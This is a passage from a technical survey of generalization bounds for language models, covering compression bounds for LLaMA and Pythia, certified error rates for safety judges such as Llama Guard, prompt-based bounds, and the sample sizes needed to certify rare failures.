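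| Model, at 2 bits per weight | Bound on BPD | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.55% |
| LLaMA2-7B, chat version | 4.54 | 49.10% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-13B, chat version | 4.77 | 49.82% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 56.24% |
| LLaMA2-70B, chat version | 6.40 | 58.26% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These figures come from the paper's full list of results. The main text differs trivially for the 7B model, giving 47.50 percent, but it gives 6.39 bits and 58.26 percent for the 70B model. Those two figures almost exactly match the chat version's in the full list, so the main text probably uses the wrong row.

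The 70B model predicts text better than the 7B model but has a worse bound, and it is easy to see why. With α = 0.1, Δ is about 18.1 bits for LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the 7B model's description is 14 billion bits long, and the margin is

$$18.1\times\sqrt{\frac{14\times10^9\times0.693}{2\times1.2\times10^{12}}}\approx1.2\text{ bits}$$

The 70B model's description is ten times as long as the 7B model's, so its margin is √10 times as wide, about 3.6 bits. Subtracting the margins from the bounds leaves about 3.1 bits for the 7B model and 2.5 for the 70B model, mostly empirical risk. The larger model's better predictions don't make up for its longer description. Keeping more bits per weight loosened the BPD bounds for the same reason. At 4 bits per weight, the 70B model's bound was 7.33.

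The chat versions are LLaMA models that Meta fine-tuned for dialogue. Their bounds are about a quarter of a bit looser at every size, and Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning hurts generalization on next-token prediction. But a chat model has as many weights as its base model, so the margins should be nearly equal, and the difference must come mainly from a higher loss on the sample of web text. That is unsurprising for models tuned for dialogue, and the bounds don't measure how well they hold a conversation.

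#### What a bound of 7.6 bits rules out

A bound can be non-vacuous because the model has learned very simple regularities. To see how much the simplest regularities could explain, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last k tokens elsewhere. With k = 0, the chain uses only each token's overall frequency. They compared these chains with versions of GPT-2 that also saw only the last k tokens. The table gives the bounds on BPD.

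| Tokens of context | GPT-2 small, quantized | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

Longer contexts make the Markov chain's bound worse after k = 1, because the chain stores a count for every combination of tokens in its training data, so its description grows quickly. GPT-2 stores what it learns about longer contexts much more compactly. These simple chains therefore cannot achieve a bound of 7.6.

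The 2023 SubLoRA bound of 12.12 bits is weaker than the 11.3 bits that token frequencies alone achieve in this comparison. The two bounds limit different quantities, so they aren't strictly comparable, but together with the shuffling experiment, this suggests that the SubLoRA bound guarantees little more than that the model has learned which words are common.

GPT-2's average loss falls by only 0.3 bits when its context grows from 4 tokens to 1,024. The bound certifies mostly short-range patterns, but much of what people value in a language model depends on longer ones. Longer patterns may well contribute to the model's performance, but they barely change an average over all tokens.

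In a further experiment on compression, researchers trained one GPT-2 small on number sequences from short arithmetic programs and another on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the model trained on random sequences lost its training accuracy much faster. A random sequence can only be memorized, which takes many bits. A compressed model may thus keep general patterns while losing particular facts, so its average loss can be a poor guide to its behavior on any one fact.

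The restriction to sampled contexts is natural in antibody design. Biologists often start from known sequences of amino acids and use a model to suggest changes. The known sequences are the sampled contexts, and the model predicts the next amino acid. For a model with 94 million parameters, trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing. In general use, however, people can't count on meeting the same contexts again. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that future bounds could combine the independence of documents with the larger number of tokens inside them. Such a bound might cover new documents without requiring compression as severe as SubLoRA's.

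### Why the margin might shrink as models grow

In the LLaMA comparison the sample stayed the same while the models grew, but developers normally increase the training data along with the model. Research on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more parameters and data, found that a fixed computing budget gives the lowest loss with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model trained at this ratio *compute-optimal*. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) ask why the difference between training loss and test loss doesn't eventually make up most of the test loss for these models. If the difference stayed constant as training loss fell, larger models would at some point stop getting much better on new text, which nobody has observed.

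Azuma's inequality can't explain it. Define the complexity $\mathcal C$ as the description length per token, in nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. With D training tokens, N parameters and b bits per parameter,

$$\mathcal C=\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2+\frac1D\ln\frac{|K|}{\delta}$$

K is a finite grid of values for a parameter in the proof, and the second term is negligible. Since N/D stays at 1/20, $\mathcal C$ depends only on b. The margin from Azuma's inequality is proportional to √$\mathcal C$, so it is the same for every compute-optimal model at a given b.

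#### An inequality that uses the variation in the losses

Like Hoeffding's inequality, Azuma's makes no use of the fact that losses usually vary less than their range permits. An inequality due to David Freedman does, but it requires the true variance of the losses, which nobody knows. Finzi and colleagues prove a version that uses only measurable quantities. At each position they compare the model's actual loss with the loss the model would expect if its own predicted probabilities were correct. The typical size of the difference determines a number Σ, the *loss variation*. With high probability,

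$$\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}\;\le\;\Delta\,\mathcal C+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}$$

where the expected loss is again an average over redrawn next tokens in the sampled contexts. If Σ is small, the margin is nearly proportional to $\mathcal C$ instead of √$\mathcal C$. This is a large improvement when $\mathcal C$ is well below 1.

They then choose the amount of smoothing by calculation rather than by trial, which gives α ≈ $\mathcal C$/(1 + $\mathcal C$). Writing $\hat R_h$ for the original model's training loss and $\hat R_q$ for the training loss after rounding the weights, they get a bound on the risk of the smoothed and rounded model:

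$$R_{sq}\;\le\;\hat R_h+\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R_h)$$

In the paper's example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter give a $\mathcal C$ of about 1/9.

| Term | Where it comes from | Size in the example (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal C\ln V$ | Complexity times the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
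| $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ | Variation in the losses | 0.03 |
| $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ | Smoothing the predictions | 0.47 |
| $\hat R_q-\hat R_h$ | Rounding the weights | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.8 nats. Training loss in this setting is around 2 nats, so the bound on the expected loss is a little under 4 nats. Uniform guessing would give about 11. At the same $\mathcal C$, Azuma's inequality with α = 0.1 gives a margin of about 3.1 nats, before adding the losses from smoothing and rounding.

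The difference is greater for models with more training tokens per parameter. For LLaMA2-7B on Amber, at 2 bits per weight, $\mathcal C$ is about 0.008. The Azuma margin was about 1.2 bits, while the first three terms of the new bound add up to about 0.34 bits if Σ is around 0.3. For the 70B model, they add up to about 1.9 bits, compared with an Azuma margin of 3.6 bits. Nobody has reported Σ for these models, but the result isn't very sensitive to it.

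#### Results on Pythia

Finzi and colleagues computed their bound for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose Pythia because its training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They picked the checkpoint closest to 20 training tokens per parameter from each model's training run and rounded the weights to 4 bits. The rounding failed for the 12-billion-parameter model, so they left it out. They had to interpolate between checkpoints for the two smallest models.

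The bound improved with model size, roughly in step with the training loss. The loss variation also fell with size, following the curve 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), as did the rounding error. But these two terms together contribute only a fraction of a nat. At 4 bits per parameter, $\mathcal C\ln V$ and √(2$\mathcal C$) add up to about 2.0 nats for a compute-optimal model of any size. So at a fixed number of bits per parameter, the inequality implies smaller margins for larger models, consistent with the paper's title, but these margins do not go to zero. They could do so only if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter.

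#### How much information a model takes in

A reason to expect this comes from *prequential coding*, which measures a model's information content by how it learned instead of by how many weights it has. Suppose a sender transmits the training data to a receiver, and both start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained model's predictions. Both then train on that batch in the same way, so their models remain identical. The sender encodes the next batch using the improved predictions, and the process repeats. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained model. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training, which is the area under the loss curve.

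Most of that message describes the text, not the model. To isolate the model's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the length of the message that would describe the same text using the finished model:

$$\text{information in the model}\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{D}\Big[\text{loss on token }k\text{ just before training on it}-\text{final model's loss on token }k\Big]$$

Under the usual scaling laws, the loss after k tokens exceeds its eventual level by an amount proportional to k^(−β), where β is about 0.37. Summing this excess over D training tokens gives a total proportional to D^(1−β), or D^0.63. Doubling the training data then increases the information in the model by about 55 percent, so the information per token falls. In the Pythia training runs, the measured information grew roughly as N^(0.5 ± 0.1).

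If this is right, $\mathcal C$ shrinks as compute-optimal models grow, and the whole margin shrinks with it. For the Pythia models, however, the prequential estimate is larger than the 4-bit description and gives looser bounds. The researchers expect it to become the smaller of the two somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters, beyond the range they measured.

The formula also may not give an upper bound on the model's description length. A valid upper bound can subtract at most the length of the shortest description of the text given the model, but the formula subtracts the length of one particular description, which may be longer. The result can therefore be too small, and it doesn't correspond to any code from which a decoder could rebuild the model. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this part is only an estimate. The 4-bit results apply a theorem to real models, but the claim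 that the margin eventually vanishes was still a conjecture in 2025, with some evidence behind it.

The paper also makes an argument based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move in different directions. If the loss is almost flat in most directions, rounding the weights raises it only slightly, and larger models should need fewer bits per weight. Measurements of the Hessian of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model show this flatness. But the rounding method that the argument requires takes too much computation to run on real models.

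The researchers don't know why training curves or Hessians have the shapes that make models compressible. They think a better treatment of the unbounded loss could remove the √(2$\mathcal C$) term. Their bound covers only next-token prediction in the training contexts, and they note that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on text that people wrote. Generated text raises a separate difficulty because the model's own earlier outputs become part of its context.

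### Bounds since 2025

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prequential estimate with a valid code. The code describes a student model, which is trained with the help of a teacher model that learns from real data. At each step, the student generates a long list of possible training batches, using a random seed that the decoder also has. The encoder picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution. The student trains on this batch, and the code records only the batch's position in the list.

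Recording the position takes roughly KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, which is very few when the two models nearly agree. A decoder can repeat the process from the seed and the recorded positions, without the teacher or the real data. The new code specifies only how the teacher's distribution differs from what the student already predicts, whereas prequential coding has to specify every unpredictable word of the training text. For models with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the new code needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding.

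For compute-optimal language models, the description takes about one bit per parameter. With Σ = 0.3 and GPT-2's vocabulary, going from four bits per parameter to one reduces the margin from about 2.1 nats to 0.7. The bounds were tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that doesn't worsen the model's predictions. They also improved with size for models of up to billions of parameters, and the number of bits per parameter fell as a power law when the smallest models were excluded. These results support the 2025 conjecture with a real code, although a margin of zero is still an extrapolation.

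The length of the code also reflects memorization. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but the code grew longer with each pass, and the bound was best after about one pass. A code that used 4 bits per weight would have stayed the same length, because its length depends only on the number of weights.

Like other compression bounds, this one covers only the compressed model, which here is the student. Computing the description length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, and doing so for a finished model requires training a student. Producing the compressed file is impractical because the encoder's running time grows exponentially with the KL divergence. The theorem requires only that the file could exist, and the researchers compute an upper limit on its expected length. The left-hand side of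 the bound is still the token-level quantity, with its fixed contexts.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) aims for a bound that doesn't require describing the weights. Its complexity term counts the ways to choose P features of the model's internal activity from a dictionary of m. The logarithm of that number is at most P ln(em/P), which can be far smaller than the description length of billions of weights. But the bound has extra terms for the error from replacing the model's activity with these features, and it depends on two assumptions that the compression bounds don't need.

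No published pretraining bound appears to cover a leading model from 2025 or 2026. LLaMA2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, seems to be the largest model that has one. Outsiders can't compute a description length for closed models because they lack the weights. The theorem could be applied to newer open-weight models, since anyone could round the weights and measure the loss on a public dataset, as Lotfi and colleagues did.

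Some recent work covers later stages of training, where the descriptions can be much shorter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers models trained on answers that are checked automatically. The description only has to include the change that this training makes to the pretrained weights. The bound is on the reward for the model's answers, which is closer to what users care about than the loss on web text.

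## Bounds for safety classifiers and prompts

Adapting a pretrained model to a narrow task may change it very little, and when the decoder contains the pretrained weights, only the change counts toward the description length in a compression bound. Lamb and colleagues show how to adapt a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters using about 80 bits, whereas describing a whole model of that size takes billions. With such a short description, fewer than a thousand labelled examples can be enough for a bound to guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

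### What the certificate for a judge covers

Developers often use a judge, also called a guardrail, to decide whether to block a chat model's response. In the framework of Lamb and colleagues, a prompt x comes from a fixed distribution D, and a fixed chat model G, the *generator*, produces a response y. A label z*(x, y) records whether the pair is safe. The risk of a judge h is its expected loss over such pairs:

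$$R_G(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim G(x)}\big[\ell\big(h(x,y),\,z^*(x,y)\big)\big]$$

The bounds cover two losses, the 0–1 loss and the Brier loss. Under the 0–1 loss, the risk is the judge's error rate. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the label (0 or 1) and the probability the judge assigns to the verdict labeled 1. It penalizes confident errors more heavily, which matters when a developer blocks responses above a probability threshold.

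The error rate counts a missed harmful response and a false alarm equally. If 5 percent of responses are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 5 percent. A developer who mainly cares about misses would need a separate bound for harmful pairs, and only those pairs would count toward the sample size.

### An adaptation of 80 bits

Ordinary LoRA still requires far too long a description. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guardrail model, a rank-4 LoRA update takes about 2 million bits even at 2 bits per number. A more compact method that other researchers developed, TinyLoRA, writes each adapted matrix as

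$$W=W_0+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of the pretrained weights W₀, and the P_i are random matrices generated from a seed. Training adjusts only the u numbers v_i. In the tied version, all the matrices in a layer share the same v_i, so with u = 1 there is one adjustable number per layer.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers, so storing one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. Rounding also requires a scale to convert the stored integers back into weights, and storing a 16-bit scale for every layer adds 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues use a single scale for all layers, a variant they call LoRA-GT, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 80. The 2-bit code allows only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the adaptation can only move each layer one step forward or backward along a fixed direction, or leave it unchanged,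 and the step size is the same for every layer.

Adding the code for the file's length gives an upper limit on the KL divergence from the prior. For a file of |h| bits,

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\Big(|h|+\lfloor\log_2|h|\rfloor+2\big\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2|h|\rfloor+1)\big\rfloor+1\Big)\ln 2$$

This comes to 91 bits (63 nats) for the 80-bit description and 592 bits for the 576-bit one. The real files are slightly longer because they also record the random seed and a few settings. If a judge gets 15 percent of 792 examples wrong and δ = 0.05, the binary-KL form gives a bound of about 34 percent for the shorter description and 65 percent for the longer one. Guessing between two verdicts is wrong half the time, so the 65 percent bound is vacuous, while the 34 percent bound obtained with the shared scale is useful.

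With rounding this coarse, a scale large enough to fit the largest number turns everything below a third of that number into zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore search for a smaller scale, which clips a few large numbers but preserves more of the small ones. At 2 bits, this reduced the average increase in loss caused by rounding from 0.125 to 0.065. At 4 bits, the increase was under 0.01 with either scale.

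### Results for five judges and four datasets

The experiments cover two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guardrail family. These five judges have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of LoRA-GT's results across the judges, with error rates in percent. The last column compares LoRA-GT's test error with that of ordinary LoRA.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error | Certified error | Certified Brier loss | Extra test error, in points |
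|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4 | 36.0–39.5 | 0.307–0.337 | 3.1–9.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2 | 25.8–30.5 | 0.217–0.267 | 3.6–9.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2 | 17.8–32.2 | 0.142–0.224 | 2.8–16.4 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3 | 16.9–22.6 | 0.129–0.160 | 2.1–6.7 |

On BeaverTails, the certified error is within two percentage points of the test error for every judge. Ordinary LoRA's bound there is 100 percent, because its descriptions take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. LoRA-GT has the tightest bound in every comparison, for both losses.

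The size of the judge hardly affects the bound. On BeaverTails, the certified error is 17.4 percent for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 16.9 percent for the largest, which has 13 times as many parameters. The bound depends instead on the ratio of description length to sample size. On the two small datasets, 2 bits per number tended to give the best bounds. With more data, 4 bits tended to be better, because the shorter description at 2 bits no longer made up for the extra errors from coarse rounding. For the larger Llama Guard on BeaverTails, the best description used four numbers per layer at 4 bits each, or 528 bits including the scale.

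Some of these results are weaker than they look. All five Brier bounds on Egida are vacuous in the sense used here, although the paper counts them as non-vacuous, because they are no better than the Brier loss of 0.25 that a judge gets by always giving a probability of one half. On Aegis, the smaller Llama Guard gets 28.2 percent of the test examples wrong with LoRA-GT and 11.8 percent with LoRA, although the paper describes the loss of accuracy as generally slight. On BeaverTails, most of the loss was there before rounding, so it comes from having so few numbers to adjust.

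On small datasets, it may be better not to adapt the judge. An unadapted judge needs no description, and if it never trained on the sample, the whole sample can serve as a test set. On Egida, an unadapted judge with an error rate of 31 percent would have a bound of about 35 percent, lower than the bound for any of the adapted judges.

### Conditions on the certificate

The base model can have learned a great deal about safety, but it must not have been trained on the certification sample. All four datasets are public, and Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of the base models having been trained on them. This doesn't rule out the possibility, so anyone who needs a certificate for a real system would do better to collect fresh examples.

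The theorem also assumes the labels are correct. For Egida, five people labelled each response, and the majority vote set the final label. The certificate limits how often the judge disagrees with that label. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the judge's true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the certified rate.

The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution that the judge will be used on. Several responses to the same prompt, for instance, would not be independent and would make the effective sample smaller. The researchers dropped prompts of more than 5,000 characters and responses of more than 10,000 from Egida and Aegis, so the certificates for those datasets don't cover longer conversations. Adversarial prompts, such as Egida's attempts to get models to break their safety rules, are allowed as long as the prompts in deployment come from the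 same distribution.

A certificate also holds only if the generator, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. The BeaverTails responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, so the tightest certificates are weak evidence of how accurately judges classify responses from current chat models. Egida's responses come from ten open models, and its certificate bounds only the judge's error rate on the mixture. If each model contributed a tenth of the responses, a judge with an error rate of 10 percent could be wrong about every response from one of them.

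### Prompts as short descriptions

Another way to adapt a frozen model is to write a prompt, which is then the whole description of the classifier. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues used a language model as the prior, so a prompt's weight is the probability the model assigns to its text. A prompt that reads like ordinary language therefore takes few bits to describe. For image classification with thousands of examples, their bounds were within a few percentage points of the test error.

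Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried this with a few hundred examples, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. They gave the language model that supplied the prior a description of the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. They then searched automatically for a prompt with both a low error rate and a low bound.

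The search found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes only 25 bits to encode under this prior. The bound on its error rate was 46.8 percent at 90 percent confidence, and its test error was 11.2 percent. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt, which takes 120 bits. It made fewer errors on the training examples, but its bound was above 100 percent and its test error was 14.1 percent. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in test error is within the margin of uncertainty and that a bound of 46.8 percent is too high to be useful.

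The reported figure corresponds to a sample of about 255 examples, for which the tighter binary-KL inequality would give a bound of about 31 percent. But the search tests promising prompts on more examples, so the sample size depends on the results. Allowing for 300 possible sample sizes would raise the bound to about 34 percent.

Another prior, based on prompts from an earlier search, gave a bound of 69.5 percent. The bound is valid only if the earlier search used different examples.

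This method needs short prompts. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that performance on a sample carries over to the whole distribution when the number of examples is much larger than the length of the prompt. It also proves that this requirement cannot be relaxed much, because a prompt whose length is proportional to the number of examples can overfit them.

### Certifying the training procedure

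Another approach is to examine how much the trained model would change if some training examples were different. If replacing one example barely changes the model's losses, the model can't depend heavily on any single example, which limits overfitting. Researchers call this property *stability*. Proving it for neural networks has usually required assumptions that real training doesn't satisfy.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute it instead. Their method follows training step by step and keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could take if up to k of the n examples were replaced. From these intervals it computes how far the loss on a given input could vary. Let U_k be a bound on the effect of one more replacement when k examples already differ from the observed ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,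 apart from a small allowance for estimating U_k,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\text{risk}-\text{empirical risk}\big]\;\le\;\max_k\big(U_k\,e^{-\beta k}\big)\,\exp\!\left(\beta\sqrt{\tfrac n2\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tfrac{n\beta^2}{8}\right)$$

The number β sets how quickly the effect of more distant datasets fades. With their default of β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor on the right is about 3.9.

They tested this on small classifiers that detect hate speech from the internal representations of frozen language models, including Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each classifier had 16 hidden units and was trained on 500 examples. Across their experiments, they report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other methods that make no unproven approximations. The intervals widen with more layers and longer training, so the method is currently practical only for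 small classifiers on top of a frozen model.

The left-hand side is an average over all the training sets one might have drawn, so it describes the training procedure, not the particular classifier it produced. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also give a bound for the particular classifier, but with 500 examples it multiplies the largest possible variation in loss by about 56. The main bound also uses 500 validation examples to estimate U_k. If those examples were used as an ordinary test set, they would limit the classifier's error rate to within 5.5 percentage points of its measured value.

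### Why not use a held-out test set?

A skeptic could object to all of these bounds because a developer can instead set some labelled examples aside. The judge is then fixed before anyone looks at those examples, so its description length no longer matters, and the certificate depends only on the number of held-out examples and the judge's errors on them.

#### Tightness

One can work out how many examples this takes. If the judge makes errors at the same rate on both samples, the two methods give the same bound when

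$$\frac{n_{\text{held-out}}}{n}=\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}$$

For an 80-bit description on Egida, the ratio is about 4 percent, or 34 of the 792 examples. With 79 held-out examples and an error rate of 15 percent, the held-out bound is about 26 percent, compared with 34 percent for the compression bound on the full sample.

In their appendix, Lamb and colleagues compare compression bounds with held-out bounds experimentally, holding out between 0.1 and 50 percent of the training data. The compression bounds are tighter when the held-out fraction is very small, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. Held-out bounds become tighter at around 10 percent on these two datasets and 1 percent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound never differ by more than 3 points.

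This comparison may still favor compression too much, because a held-out bound also lets the developer use a more accurate judge. Ordinary LoRA had error rates between 8.7 and 11.2 percent on Egida's 196 test examples. That gives a bound of at most about 20 percent for each judge, even after allowing for the choice among several LoRA settings, compared with at least 36 percent for LoRA-GT. On BeaverTails, the same calculation gives a bound of about 15 percent for ordinary LoRA, below LoRA-GT's 16.9 to 22.6 percent.

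Earlier work on very small samples reached a similar conclusion. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), Foong and colleagues studied simple artificial classification tasks with around 30 examples. This setting should favor PAC-Bayes bounds, since holding out even a few examples hurts training. They optimized both the prior and the form of the bound. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with a commonly used test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds were tighter.

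#### Cost in labelled data

Holding out some of the scarce safety labels doesn't seem to hurt these judges' accuracy much. In one experiment, Lamb and colleagues chose among nine LoRA-GT settings for the smaller Llama Guard, using either the compression bound or the error rate on a held-out tenth of the data. The judges chosen by held-out error trained on only 90 percent of the data and had an average test error of 20.9 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for those chosen by the bound. This is unsurprising because an adaptation of a few hundred bits can't hold much information from the extra examples.

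The savings also disappear if the generator changes. Lamb and colleagues suggest recomputing the certificate for the same judge on a new labelled sample, but the judge never trained on that sample, so the developer can use it as a test set and ignore the description length.

#### Insight

Lamb and colleagues argue that a held-out bound gives no information about why a judge generalizes. Two adaptations with the same held-out error get the same bound, even if one's description is a thousand times as long as the other's. Compression bounds distinguish such adaptations, and in 39 of 40 comparisons the order of the bounds matched the order of the description lengths.

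That match is weak evidence that description length explains how well the judges generalize, because description length is part of the formula for the bound. Ordinary LoRA had the longest descriptions and the worst bounds, but also the lowest test error for every judge on every dataset. The experiments show that a very short adaptation is enough for a fairly good judge with a guarantee, but not that shorter adaptations generalize better or that LoRA's extra bits do any harm.

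#### Choosing a threshold with held-out data

Held-out data can also support guarantees closer to what a developer needs. In conformal prediction, the judge can output "safe", "unsafe" or both, and held-out examples are used to set the threshold for including a label so that the output contains the true label with, say, 95 percent probability. A developer could have a person review the cases that receive both labels. More generally, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes how to limit a chosen risk without assuming anything about the model's quality or the distribution's shape.

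*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives one such method. Suppose a developer wants the judge to miss at most 5 percent of harmful responses and has to choose a threshold, the probability of harm above which the judge blocks a response. For each candidate threshold, the developer uses held-out harmful responses to test the hypothesis that the miss rate is above 5 percent. A threshold is acceptable if the test rejects this hypothesis after a correction for testing several thresholds at once. The developer can then pick the acceptable threshold with the fewest false alarms. Prompt Risk Control, a method from 2024, uses the same kind of guarantee to choose prompts.

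## Why a bound on average loss leaves rare failures open

A developer can use held-out data to guarantee that a judge misses at most 5 percent of harmful responses. That may be good enough for insults, but the acceptable probability of a catastrophic action might be one in a billion per use.

Two separate problems prevent a guarantee that the probability of failure is as low as one in a billion. First, the sample size limits how low a failure probability can be certified, and for existing samples that limit is far above that level. Second, a model can have a short description and a low average loss and still behave disastrously under a condition missing from the sample.

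### How small a failure probability a sample can certify

The most favorable case is a finished model that passes n independent held-out trials without a single failure. The bound for a model with no errors reduces to ln(1/δ)/n, so the 95 percent upper limit on p, its failure probability per use, is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke harmful responses. A model that responds harmlessly to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public benchmark of this type, could still fail on up to 0.58 percent of similar prompts. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

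Compression bounds need more data because the description adds to the numerator. If a model makes no errors on the sample, the binary-KL form gives a limit of about

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}$$

For the 80-bit adaptation of a safety classifier, the KL divergence is at most 63 nats. With the 300,567 examples in BeaverTails and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.7, so the limit is 72.7/300,567, or 2.4×10⁻⁴. That is about one error in 4,100 responses. This is the lowest value the formula from Lamb and colleagues could give for a perfect judge. They don't report it, since their judges make errors.

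A whole language model has a far longer description. LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight takes 14 billion bits, or 9.7 billion nats, and the Amber dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens. Suppose some kind of prediction error never occurred on those tokens. The no-error bound, which a martingale argument extends to tokens, would allow that error on 0.8 percent of tokens, or about four in a 500-token answer. The inequality that Lotfi and colleagues use has a square root and would allow it on 6.4 percent. Neither figure covers failures that occur only in new contexts.

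The table gives the number of error-free data points that each method needs, calculated from these formulas with δ = 0.05. The last column counts tokens.

| Limit on the failure probability | Held-out test | 80-bit description | 14-billion-bit description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 72,000 | 9.7 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7.4 million | 970 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 770 million | 97 quadrillion |
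| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 79 billion | 9.7 quintillion |

More efficient codes make little difference. For compute-optimal models, Qiu and colleagues' code achieves roughly one bit per parameter, with 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the limit can't go below 3.5 percent of tokens.

A developer can avoid the penalty for description length by using held-out data, but the limit of 3/n comes from sampling itself. A model with a failure probability of 3/n will show no failures in n samples one time in twenty, so no analysis of those samples can rule out that probability without a further assumption. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a feasible number of samples without a failure also cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

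A developer may be able to afford 3 billion trials if the responses are short. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $3 million. But the developer also has to recognize the failures. A judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag 300,000 harmless responses for people to review, and if it misses half of the real failures, the developer needs twice as many trials. For an agent whose tasks cost a dollar each, the trials alone would cost $3 billion.

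The necessary limit on p, the probability of failure per use, also depends on how much people use the model. To keep the chance of even one failure in N uses below 10 percent, p has to be below about 0.1/N. Certifying that takes about 30N failure-free trials, so the developer would have to test the model thirty times as much as people will use it.

Kaur instead measures the value of a clean record by how far it shifts the odds toward a failure rate of p/2 and away from p. With 520 prompts, a clean record multiplies those odds by about 14 if p is 1 percent, but raises them by only about a quarter of a percent if p is 10⁻⁵. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean record can't double the odds if p is below about 1.4×10⁻⁵. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

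This applies to tests that sample prompts without searching for failures. A search that usually succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones gives much more evidence per trial. In Kaur's illustration, the search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, so a single unsuccessful search shifts the odds by a factor of nine toward the model being safe. Those two percentages are hard to know for a kind of catastrophe that nobody has observed.

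### A rare failure barely changes the average

Bounds on the log loss have a further problem, because a rare failure barely changes the average. In the LLaMA experiments, the loss on a token lies in an interval about 18 bits wide. If an event occurs on one token in a billion and changes the loss by the full 18 bits, the average changes by 1.8×10⁻⁸ bits. The margin in LLaMA2-7B's bound is 1.2 bits, almost 70 million times as large.

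By Markov's inequality, the probability that a loss reaches a given value is at most the average loss divided by that value. The bound on LLaMA2-7B's average loss is 4.28 bits, and with α = 0.1 the largest possible loss is log₂(32,000/0.1), or 18.3 bits, so at most 23 percent of tokens can have the largest possible loss. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would require an average loss below 1.8×10⁻⁸ bits. No language model can achieve this, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several plausible words a writer will choose.

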